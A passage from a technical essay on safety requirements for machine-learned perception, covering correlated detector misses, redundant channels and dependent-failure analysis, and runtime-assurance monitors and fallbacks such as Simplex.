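independent samples. The gap between the highest tolerable rate and the required one is 0.024, and Pai takes half of it as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples. If a network then misses at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112 and so below 0.124.

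Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples. If Pai had used the whole gap of 0.024, about 6,600 samples would have been enough. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative because it holds for any distribution of errors. A normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, needs about 6,800 samples for the original tolerance.

The samples must be independent and representative of the operating domain. At twelve images per sign, 2,200 approaches would supply the required total, but images from one approach are nearly alike. If each approach counts as one independent sample, the test needs about 26,400 approaches. An assessor should therefore ask how many different signs, airports and days the images come from.

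### When the misses are not independent

The network has 1.2 seconds to find the sign. In that time the aircraft moves from 85 to 66 metres away from it, so the sign grows by less than a third in the image. The light, the dirt on the sign and the background hardly change, so the misses are likely to cluster.

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes persistent misses to lasting features of the object and its surroundings. It gives the example of a distant black car, which absorbs much of the lidar's light. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates the consequences of such misses for a car following another vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, while the length of the longest gap between detections had a much greater effect throughout.

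The following table applies Pai's rule of 6 in 12 to several invented patterns of misses. The allowance is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

| Pattern of misses | Miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 0.1 | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Network misses 1 sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, and nothing else | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5 times |
| Network misses 1 sign in 100 in all 12 images; its other misses are independent | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 times |
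| Network misses 1 sign in 10 in all 12 images, and nothing else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 times |
| Network misses exactly 7 images of 17% of signs, and nothing else | 0.1 | 0.17 | About 860 times |
| Network misses every third image of every sign | 0.33 | 0 | None used |

Perfectly correlated misses, in the fourth row, exceed the allowance by a factor of 500, even though the network meets its limit of 0.1. The fifth row is somewhat worse because the network misses a sign no more times than it takes to make the rule fail.

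The second row matters most in practice. Its network misses only one image in 1,000, a hundredth of the rate the requirement allows, but the component misses five times as many signs as allowed. If just one sign in 5,000 is permanently undetectable, the component has already reached its limit for missed signs. Such signs add only 0.0002 to the miss rate per image, which a test of that rate would never reveal. The last row shows that a network can also fail the requirement by a wide margin while the component confirms every sign.

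### Does the defence of independence hold?

Pai knows that the images are correlated and assumes independence only to set requirements, not to verify them. Pai defends this by saying that the requirements meet the target "by construction". Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the ideal, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong. Pai therefore takes requirements based on random behaviour to describe the worst tolerable performance.

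This last argument fails. Random misses lie between the two extremes, but a real detector with persistent misses lies between random behaviour and the worst case, so requirements derived from random misses are too lenient for it. The claim that these requirements meet the target by construction has the same weakness, because the construction assumes that misses are independent. As the table shows, a network can satisfy the limit of 0.1 and still miss far too many signs.

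The distinction between setting and verifying requirements is more defensible. Pai's list begins with a requirement that the whole component miss fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, and Pai wants engineers to verify this requirement with correlated data as well. A component that passes such a test is good enough regardless of how its misses cluster. The per-image limit then becomes a training target, and if it turns out to be too lenient, the only harm is having to train the component again. It becomes dangerous if a manufacturer gives a supplier only the per-image limit of 0.1, or accepts the per-image result because it is easier to measure.

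Testing the first requirement directly may not take more approaches than testing the limit per image, which takes 26,400. If a component confirms about 15,000 representative signs in a row, its miss rate is below 1 in 5,000 with 95% confidence. For 99.9% confidence, it needs about 34,500. The direct test requires independence only between approaches. However, a good component can fail it by chance. One that misses 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs would get through 15,000 approaches without a miss slightly less than half the time.

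Engineers could also drop the assumption when they set the limit. For any pattern of misses, the chance of seven or more is at most 12p/7, since the average number of misses is 12p. Keeping that chance below 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires a miss rate of at most 0.00012 per image, or 1 in 8,600. That limit is safe but would rule out many components that work well, such as the one in the table's last row.

A compromise is to model how misses persist over time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, which changes only occasionally. For robots, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) lowers the assumed detection probability to allow for correlation over time. Both approaches need data on how long misses last. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) instead treats frames as independent, so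 a detector that finds 90% of people needs 1.1 frames on average to find one. This average is of little use when the detector misses the same person for seconds.

### The earlier limit of 0.19

For the same target, Dmitriev and colleagues allowed the network to miss 19% of images, almost twice Pai's limit. They required five detections instead of six. They also used a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, although they acknowledged that a binomial distribution is more precise. Pai considers their justification for both choices weak.

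The lower threshold explains most of the gap between 0.124 and 0.19. With a threshold of five detections, the binomial formula gives a highest tolerable miss rate of about 0.17. The Poisson distribution does not explain the rest, because it makes eight or more misses more likely than the binomial does and would have given a limit of about 0.13 with the same allowance. At a miss rate of 0.19, the component would miss 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of signs even if the misses were independent. This is twice the allowance, and equals the allowance before it was halved to account for two signs per flight, so the earlier limit of 0.19 may have been calculated from the unhalved figure. Pai's final limit of 0.1 also includes a margin.

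Pai's calculation is the better one, but its correction is small compared with the effect of correlation between misses. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 0.19 exceeds the allowance by a factor of two. Both analyses assume independence, which can hide an error of a factor of several hundred.

### What the derivation leaves out

Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, and assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for one. False alarms therefore get no share of the detector's allowance, although the fault tree includes them. Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. If engineers reserved half of the allowance for false alarms, the highest tolerable miss rate would fall from 0.124 to about 0.111. The limit of 0.1 would still satisfy the formula, but with less margin.

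False alarms also restrict the choice of threshold. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images that contain none, again independently. Requiring five detections instead of six would then make false confirmations eight times as frequent. The lower threshold of Dmitriev and colleagues may therefore make the miss-rate requirement easier for the network to meet but cause more unnecessary warnings.

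Robustness, the ability to cope with blurred or otherwise disturbed images, is also missing. Pai suggests dividing the tolerable error rate between disturbed and ordinary images in future work. If 0.03 of the 0.124 were allotted to disturbed images, 0.094 would remain for ordinary ones, which is less than the present limit. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) instead attaches conditions to the performance requirement, such as the maximum sensor noise at which a pedestrian detector must keep its accuracy. Engineers can then test each range of conditions separately, so a good result on clear images cannot compensate for a bad one on noisy images.

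Finally, the miss rate can drift as the mix of images changes, as it did for the car sold in a rural district. Suppose a network misses 5% of images in clear weather and 40% in snow. If 10% of approaches are in snow, the average miss rate is 0.085, which meets the limit. In a month with 30% snow, it rises to 0.155. Pai therefore wants engineers to describe the operating domain carefully and state how long they expect the mix to stay stable.

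### Requirements for each condition

In the same example, a limit on the average miss rate per image can fail even without drift, because the average can hide poor performance in one condition. If the network misses the sign in 40% of images taken in snow, the component misses about 16% of signs there, even if misses are independent between images. If 10% of signs are encountered in snow, those misses amount to about 1.6% of all signs, about 80 times the allowance, although the average per image is acceptable. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each condition.

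A contract states a requirement on a component as a guarantee that holds under certain assumptions. The sign detector's contract might guarantee 4,999 confirmed signs out of 5,000 if the camera is clean and there is no snow. The rest of the system then has to detect snow and switch the warning off, or tell the crew not to rely on it.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (*The missing link*, 2021) build such a contract for a lidar detector in a car travelling at up to 40 km/h. They consider a stopped car ahead and assume all other parts work as designed. The tracking software stops tracking the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and another 5 frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable. They therefore calculate the chance of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach.

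They do this separately for crowded and ordinary scenes. The detector missed 4.5% of frames in crowded scenes and 5.2% in ordinary ones, but only 67 crowded frames were available. Allowing for sampling error raised the crowded rate to 11%, which put the calculated chance of a dangerous sequence at 2 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 10 million at the measured 4.5%. Crowded scenes dominate the total mainly because there were so few crowded frames, and collecting more might reduce the calculated risk more than retraining the detector would.

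Salay and colleagues' final bound for this kind of crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The detector processes ten frames a second, so the bound allows one crash in about 126 hours of driving. The bound is cautious in assuming a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every dangerous sequence, but it also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues recognise that this is wrong for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every frame, and they want a separate formula for such cars. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the counts of 9 and 5 for a camera-based detector. Such counts depend on the tracker, speed and brakes, so engineers have to recalculate them for every new design.

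In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operating domain into combinations of weather and light and estimate the component's success rate separately for each. They tested a detector that found 65% of people overall. At dawn or dusk in fog, it found 5 of 22. Their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each estimate, which gives 6/24, or 25%, and marks the result as uncertain. For trucks on foggy nights, the data contained a single case, which the detector missed. The estimate is 1/3 instead of zero, with very high uncertainty.

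Such estimates show where to collect data or restrict operation. But Herd and colleagues treat detections within each combination as independent, although several of the 22 people may have been in the same image. The method also depends on identifying the current conditions correctly. When the researchers wrongly assigned detections from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for foggy dawns became too favourable. Even a few errors had a visible effect because there was so little real data.

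*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a method for recalculating confidence in a learned component during operation. For a car that parks itself, the method uses a fault tree to find conditions that affect detection, such as fog, light and speed. A probabilistic model then estimates from current measurements how reliable the detector is. The method also learns the limits of the operating domain from simulations. Under otherwise equal conditions, one learned rule accepts a car with dim headlights but rejects it with brighter ones, so engineers should review such limits before using them.

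### Human performance as a baseline

Where no regulation sets a numerical safety target, engineers can compare the system with what it replaces. Dong and colleagues propose that a system with learned components should be at least as safe as a human or a conventional system doing the same job. They use guidewords and fault trees to break this target down into requirements on the components. The comparison applies to the whole system, so a detector may be worse than a person at recognising signs if other parts make up for it.

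A baseline can also apply to the component itself. Pai cites a method by Hu and colleagues that alters images, for example by adding blur, and determines how much they can change without affecting human recognition. The detector must also remain reliable within that range. This gives engineers a reasoned limit for robustness, but not the number of misses the system can tolerate.

Human vision would also be a questionable standard for the taxiing aircraft, because the system exists to warn pilots who have missed a sign. If fog hides a sign from the pilots, a requirement based on human vision would not require the detector to find it either, and the crew might get no warning when they most need one.

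## Checking whether redundant parts fail independently

If one detector cannot meet its target, designers often add a second channel that does the same job, so the system fails only when both channels fail together. Engineers have long done this with hardware and sometimes with software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, where two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures.

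Suppose the car's camera and radar channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and either can trigger the brakes. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in one encounter in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels. The probability that both miss is then

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 1 in 20,000, some 50 times worse than with independence. The second channel is still useful, since the car misses 20 times fewer people than with one channel. But nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared cause. Reducing the other misses would hardly help, and neither would a third channel with the same weakness.

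A more general formula uses the correlation ρ between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both channels always miss the same people. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give this approximation for two channels with the same small miss rate p:

P(both miss) ≈ ρ · p + p²

| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss (p = 1 in 1,000) | Improvement over one channel |
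|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

Misses can be correlated even if the channels have no parts in common. Suppose both channels work perfectly except in heavy rain at night, which accounts for 1% of encounters. In those conditions, each misses one person in ten, independently of the other. Each channel's overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000, but both miss in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000 encounters. If their misses were independent across all encounters, the joint rate would be 1 in a million, which is 100 times lower. If the camera were weak at night and the radar only beside metal barriers, the joint rate could be lower still. Two different kinds of sensor are therefore usually better than two copies of the same one.

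### Splitting integrity levels

Redundancy can also relax the development requirements on each part. Under ISO 26262, engineers can split an ASIL D requirement into two redundant requirements at ASIL B, or into one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A, if the parts are sufficiently independent. Fenn and colleagues explain that aviation guidance similarly lets engineers develop a main function to DAL A and its backup to DAL C. For a learned main function, they suggest reversing the levels so that the simpler backup meets the stricter one. Engineers can divide levels between a learned function and its monitor in the same way.

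Integrity levels mainly concern faults, so an assessor who accepts the split still needs separate evidence about insufficiencies. Two detectors could both meet ASIL B and still miss people under umbrellas because neither was trained on enough images of them.

The miss rate allowed for each channel depends on how often both channels fail together. Suppose two redundant channels may both miss the same person at most once in a million cases. A limit of 1 in 1,000 for each channel is enough only if their misses are independent. If 5% of each channel's misses have a shared cause that makes both channels miss, each channel may miss only about 1 in 50,000.

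### What a dependent-failure analysis has to rule out

A dependent-failure analysis looks for ways in which supposedly separate parts could fail together. Hardware engineers have done such analyses for decades. They cover common-cause failures, such as a power cut that stops both channels, and cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes another fail. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

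Learned components add causes that don't appear in a wiring diagram:

| What the channels share | How both could miss a pedestrian | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or its position | Dirt covers the one window that both sensors look through | Trace each channel back to its sensors and their mountings |
| Power supply or processor | One electrical fault stops both | Disconnect each supply in turn |
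| Clock | Wrong timestamps put the person in the wrong place in both channels | Shift the clock and see whether any part notices |
| Training data | Neither detector has seen enough wheelchair users | Compare where and when each team collected its data |
| Labels | Annotators were told to ignore half-hidden people | Read the labelling instructions |
| Pretrained model | Both detectors inherit the same weakness | Ask which model each team started from |
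| Difficult situations | Heavy rain at night weakens both channels | Compare miss rates condition by condition |

Some shared faults are hard to notice during operation. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that calibration faults can shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. Giving more weight to the better sensor does not correct this shift, so the design needs a separate calibration check. Software faults can also freeze or delay data before the system combines it.

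For the hardware and software rows, an assessor can use a dependency graph, in which arrows show which functions rely on which others. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls two functions independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. Its example is a lane detector and an obstacle detector that use the same sensor data. The paper uses this definition to rule out cascading failures between the two, but a blocked sensor could still disable both. To find common causes, the assessor must also look for any point from which paths lead to both channels.

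Errors can share a source even within one channel. Werling and colleagues found that a camera tracker's errors in position and speed were correlated, and warned that quantities estimated from the same data will generally have dependent errors.

The graph does not show training data, labels or pretrained models, so the assessor needs development records for those. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) suggests that the choice of pretrained model matters. When several such models were adapted to different text tasks, performance on the tasks rose and fell together depending on the starting model. Two suppliers that start from the same public model may therefore deliver less diversity than one would expect from separate suppliers. A radar channel with conventional software avoids all three training-related causes of shared failure.

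### Mobileye's argument for less testing

Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that separate channels make cars safer and greatly reduce the data needed to validate them. The target is at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, as much as 3.3 million cars do in a year.

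The proposal is to build three sensing subsystems with different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. A mistake can be a miss or a "ghost", a danger that does not exist. The argument does not require full independence. It assumes that any two subsystems make the same type of mistake together with a probability of at most c · p², where p is the limit for each subsystem and c is a constant that equals 1 for independent mistakes. There are three pairs of subsystems and two types of mistake, so

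P(mistake) ≤ 6 · c · p²

With c = 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Each subsystem then needs on the order of 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

Mobileye's later *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a design with two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own picture of the surroundings, and the company tested each in a separate fleet of cars. Most competitors combine data from all sensors into one picture, which Mobileye considers complementary sensing rather than redundancy. The company expects this design to need tens of thousands of hours of validation data instead of millions.

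With two channels, the saving may apply only to misses. If either channel can brake the car, their false alarms add up, as in the earlier fault tree, so each channel has to meet the limit on unneeded braking almost on its own. The majority vote in the 2017 design reduces both misses and false alarms.

Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, so the two may not fail independently. The 2017 paper argues that such weather causes different mistakes in each. The camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report one that isn't there (a ghost) because particles in the air reflect its light. Since the calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, the sensors' errors could still be approximately independent. Ghosts would also make the car drive slowly, so an unneeded emergency stop would be less dangerous. This account of the sensors is plausible, but the paper gives no measurements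 to support it and doesn't cover fog thick enough to make the lidar miss objects too.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this by a factor of about 28,700, to 52 million. If the subsystems had a correlation of only 0.01, the factor would fall to about 100, and at least 15 billion images would still be needed.

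The two calculations differ because Mobileye's keeps c fixed as the subsystems improve. This would be reasonable if the only source of dependence were a difficult condition like the rain in the earlier example, where c is 100. Each subsystem would then need ten times as much data as with c = 1, still far less than a billion hours. But if a fixed share of mistakes has a common cause, c grows as p falls. With a share of 5%, the same bound would require each subsystem to make at most one mistake in about 300 million hours, and most of the reduction in data would disappear.

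Testing cannot easily settle whether redundant parts fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation between failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion for separately written programs. They also considered the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

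In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing for automatic emergency braking. One way is to validate redundant channels separately. They think a fully independent channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for such a complex function, so this method mostly suits smaller functions. They found no method that could fully replace road tests.

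Mobileye's design is still good, because different sensors remove many common causes of failure. Inferring a specific reduction in testing from that design is the weak step. An assessor should accept the reduction only if the developer can defend a value for c, or for the share of common causes, at the very low failure rates involved.

### Separately written programs

Software engineers had a similar debate decades earlier. Knight and Leveson describe the hope that voting between several versions of a program would make up for each version being less reliable, and that the savings on testing would pay for writing the extra versions. Someone had suggested buying versions from hobbyists by mail order.

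To test the assumption that failures are independent, researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight versions failed together. One version failed 323 times, and each time a version from the other university failed too.

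According to the published failure counts, the average program failed 702 times in a million tests, and the average pair of programs failed together 13 times. Adding a second program would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 50. If the programs had failed independently, the average pair would have failed together fewer than one time in a million tests, a reduction by a factor of almost 2,000.

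Although the students had not copied from each other, several made the same mistakes in difficult parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at the chosen corner is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the second case. Having separate teams build redundant parts therefore does not guarantee that the parts will fail independently.

The programs were small and written by students, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misrepresenting it. The question is practical again because language models have made programs much easier to write.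 *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program.

### Shared errors between neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired small image classifiers. When both classifiers had the same training data, the correlation was about 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.74 for small photographs. Separate training data reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the network's structure or its starting values made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, two letter classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time are both wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

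They also tried training networks specifically to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Showing each network a digit from a different direction, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the networks' errors were still far from independent.

When both networks were very confident, they made almost all their errors on the same images, with a correlation close to 1. Wrong labels in the test data could explain part of this, because two networks that correctly recognise a mislabelled letter both count as wrong. An assessor should therefore have people re-examine shared errors before concluding that the networks have the same weakness.

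The newest measurements of correlated errors mostly concern language models. They matter for vehicles if one foundation model checks another's plans. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One pair of models from different companies gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

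Choosing models from different families does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on numerical estimates and found strongly correlated errors, with no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, judged claims from the internal states of 15 other models and found that pairing different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the internal states. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much as their correlation.

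These correlations are not directly comparable, because some studies count wrong answers and others measure how far an estimate is off. The models in each comparison received the same input, except for the networks that were given digits viewed from different directions, and none of the experiments compared a camera with a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results do not carry over directly to such different sensors. The evidence is strong against assuming independence between two networks that process the same images, but it is much less informative about channels that use different physical signals.

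### Measuring the correlation

To measure dependence, an assessor runs both channels on the same encounters and records, once per encounter, which people each channel misses. The misses should also be relevant to safety, which Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* can be judged only from the whole design.

A common measure of shared errors is error consistency:

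κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is that of independent models. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that if both models are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of answers that one copied from the other. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ is still about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

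A good safety channel is far more accurate than that. In 1,000 encounters, a channel that misses 1 person in 1,000 will on average miss only one. If the other channel misses nobody in those encounters, κ is zero however dependent the channels are, and that zero could easily be mistaken for evidence that they are independent.

For rare misses, a clearer measure is the fraction of one channel's misses that the other shares. The table shows how much data is needed to put an upper limit on this fraction with 95% confidence, assuming that each channel misses 1 person in 1,000 and the test finds no shared misses.

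| Shared misses are at most | Misses to examine | Encounters needed | Both channels miss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% (as for independent channels) | 2,995 | 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Three million encounters without a shared miss would also prove the one-in-a-million rate directly, so measuring independence saves no data. Setting a rough limit on the share needs much less data, and is often sufficient to show that a claim of full independence has little support.

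Assessors can learn more from each test by concentrating on difficult conditions. In the rain example, 1,000 encounters at night in heavy rain would produce about 100 misses per channel and 10 shared ones. Finding 10 shared misses in ordinary driving would take about 100,000 encounters. Assessors then have to weight the results by how often such conditions occur. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road-testing study that applies this kind of correction. The correction also works only for conditions that somebody has thought to test.

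Shared misses are also hard to find in recordings, because neither channel reports anything. Comparing the channels' outputs reveals only their disagreements, so people or a separate reference sensor have to establish who was there. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no labels. They give two models a pair of contradictory claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models classify both claims as true, they must share an error.

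A similar check could work in a car. If a pedestrian on an open road first appears in both channels when she is 10 metres away, both probably missed her earlier. Such cases can prove that the channels share errors, but finding none does not prove independence, because the check cannot reveal a person whom neither channel ever detects. If the evidence is inconclusive, the assessor can repeat the calculation assuming that 5% or 10% of misses have a shared cause and see whether the design still meets its target.

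## Judging monitors and fallbacks

A second channel can do a much simpler job than the first, such as checking whether the car still has room to stop and braking before that room runs out. Runtime assurance uses this idea by having a monitor and a trusted fallback limit what an untrusted component can do. Engineers then concentrate their proof on the simple parts, so an assessor has to find out whether those parts are enough to keep the system safe.

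### The Simplex design

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, Simplex, in the 1990s. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how it works:

1. An untrusted controller, which may be learned, proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out where the vehicle could be by the next check if it carries out that action.
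3. If the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from there, a switch lets the action through.
4. If not, the switch hands control to the fallback, a simpler controller that engineers have verified in advance.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's ground-collision system detected that it would soon be too late to pull up, so it rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could do this without determining why the aircraft was diving.

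Simplex is still a model for newer systems. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer at the bottom of their proposed architecture for vehicles that use foundation models.

### Switching in time

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that it is no longer safe. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback can still stop the car. If the fallback brakes with deceleration b, a car at speed v needs a distance of

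d = v² / (2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 18.75 metres.

A monitor that switched at this distance would switch too late. It checks only at intervals, the brakes take time to respond, and the untrusted controller may be accelerating in the meantime. Let t be the check interval plus the brake delay, and a the strongest acceleration the car can manage. The car may carry on only if

d > v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b)

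The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. With a check every 0.1 seconds, a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car needs 6.2 + 21.9 = 28.1 metres to stop. If the monitor used 18.75 metres instead, the car could hit the obstacle at 38 km/h.

Each of these numbers is an assumption that an assessor should trace to evidence. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor's calculation still used 6 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 41 km/h, even though the monitor's software had no error.

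The same reasoning applies to other limits. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover that must never run out of power and has no map. Its monitor adds up the energy needed for one more step forward, the same step back, a turn and the return to the last charging station. When the battery holds no more than this total, the rover turns round. In one run it turned round with 29.07 of its 100 units of energy left and reached the station with 0.07. The calculation assumed that the way back would use no more energy than the way out, and a return path that used 1% more would have stranded the rover.

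### Which part carries the burden of proof

Fenn and colleagues compare several patterns for arranging a learned component with monitors and backups in an aircraft. The patterns differ in which failures they cover and which parts must be shown to work correctly.

| Pattern | Protects against | What engineers have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel: the learned component works alone | Nothing | The learned component, in full |
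| Active monitor: a monitor blocks or flags bad outputs | Wrong outputs, but not loss of the function | The monitor |
| Backup: a second function takes over after a failure | Loss of the function | The backup, and the main function's ability to notice its own failures |
| Monitor and backup combined | Wrong outputs and loss of the function | The monitor, the switch and the backup |
| Runtime assurance: monitors with trusted inputs and one or more fallbacks | The same, including invalid inputs | Everything around the learned component |
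| Value overriding: a worst-case value replaces an uncertain one | Estimates that the component itself marks as uncertain | The uncertainty estimate and the worst-case value |
| Output modification: a fixed rule adjusts every output | Imprecise outputs, but not missing ones | The rule, and that the component misses little |

An active monitor can block a wrong steering command, but the vehicle then has no steering command at all. A backup can provide one, but in its basic form it takes over only when the main function reports a failure. Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception can detect its own failures, so they consider it more promising to combine a backup with an active monitor.

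Runtime assurance is the general form of this combination. Even if the monitor and fallback meet DAL A, the learned component still has to meet DAL C. Engineers also have to show that the monitor detects every failure of the learned component in all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think engineers can meet the last requirement by separating the parts, but doubt whether anyone can yet meet the other two.

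The boundary around the learned component also matters. Developers may be tempted to give the monitor images that the component's own software has already cleaned up. That software must then meet the same strict level as the monitor, or the monitor loses the independence that justified the design.

Value overriding suits quantities with a known worst case. Suppose a learned model estimates the grip between tyres and road at 0.7, which gives a braking distance of 16 metres from 15 m/s. If the model's uncertainty is too high, the system substitutes the worst-case grip of 0.3 and plans for 38 metres. This does not help when the model is wrong but its uncertainty is low. One variant tolerates more uncertainty when the situation looks harmless. Fenn and colleagues consider this variant unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because it uses up a margin meant for unforeseen conditions,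 and because judging whether the situation is harmless is itself a perception problem.

One example of output modification is a rule that enlarges the box a detector draws around each object. Engineers derive the amount of enlargement from the detector's accuracy in training, so that the box covers the whole object. The rule can't help if the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

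They also examine a design that looks like runtime assurance but does not reduce the proof needed for either of its components. In a collision-avoidance system for drones, neural networks handle most inputs and a conventional lookup table handles those on which the networks do badly. Only one of the two is responsible for any given input, so both need the full level of proof. The networks save memory and power, which is a good reason to use them but does not make the system safer.

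### A monitor also has to perceive

The stopping calculation took the distance to the obstacle as given. On a street, some part of the system has to detect the pedestrian before it can measure that distance. If the monitor uses a second neural network for this, that network needs the same proof as the detector it checks. Fenn and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They also cite Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who expect the main system to have better perception than its monitor, so the monitor would be overruling a system that perceives more accurately than it does.

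A monitor can detect some dangerous commands without any view of the road. For example, a turn with a radius of 20 metres at 15 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide, so the monitor can reject it. A command to continue straight ahead is harder to judge, because it is deadly only if someone is in the way. Checking commands alone therefore covers hazards such as skidding and rolling over, but few collisions.

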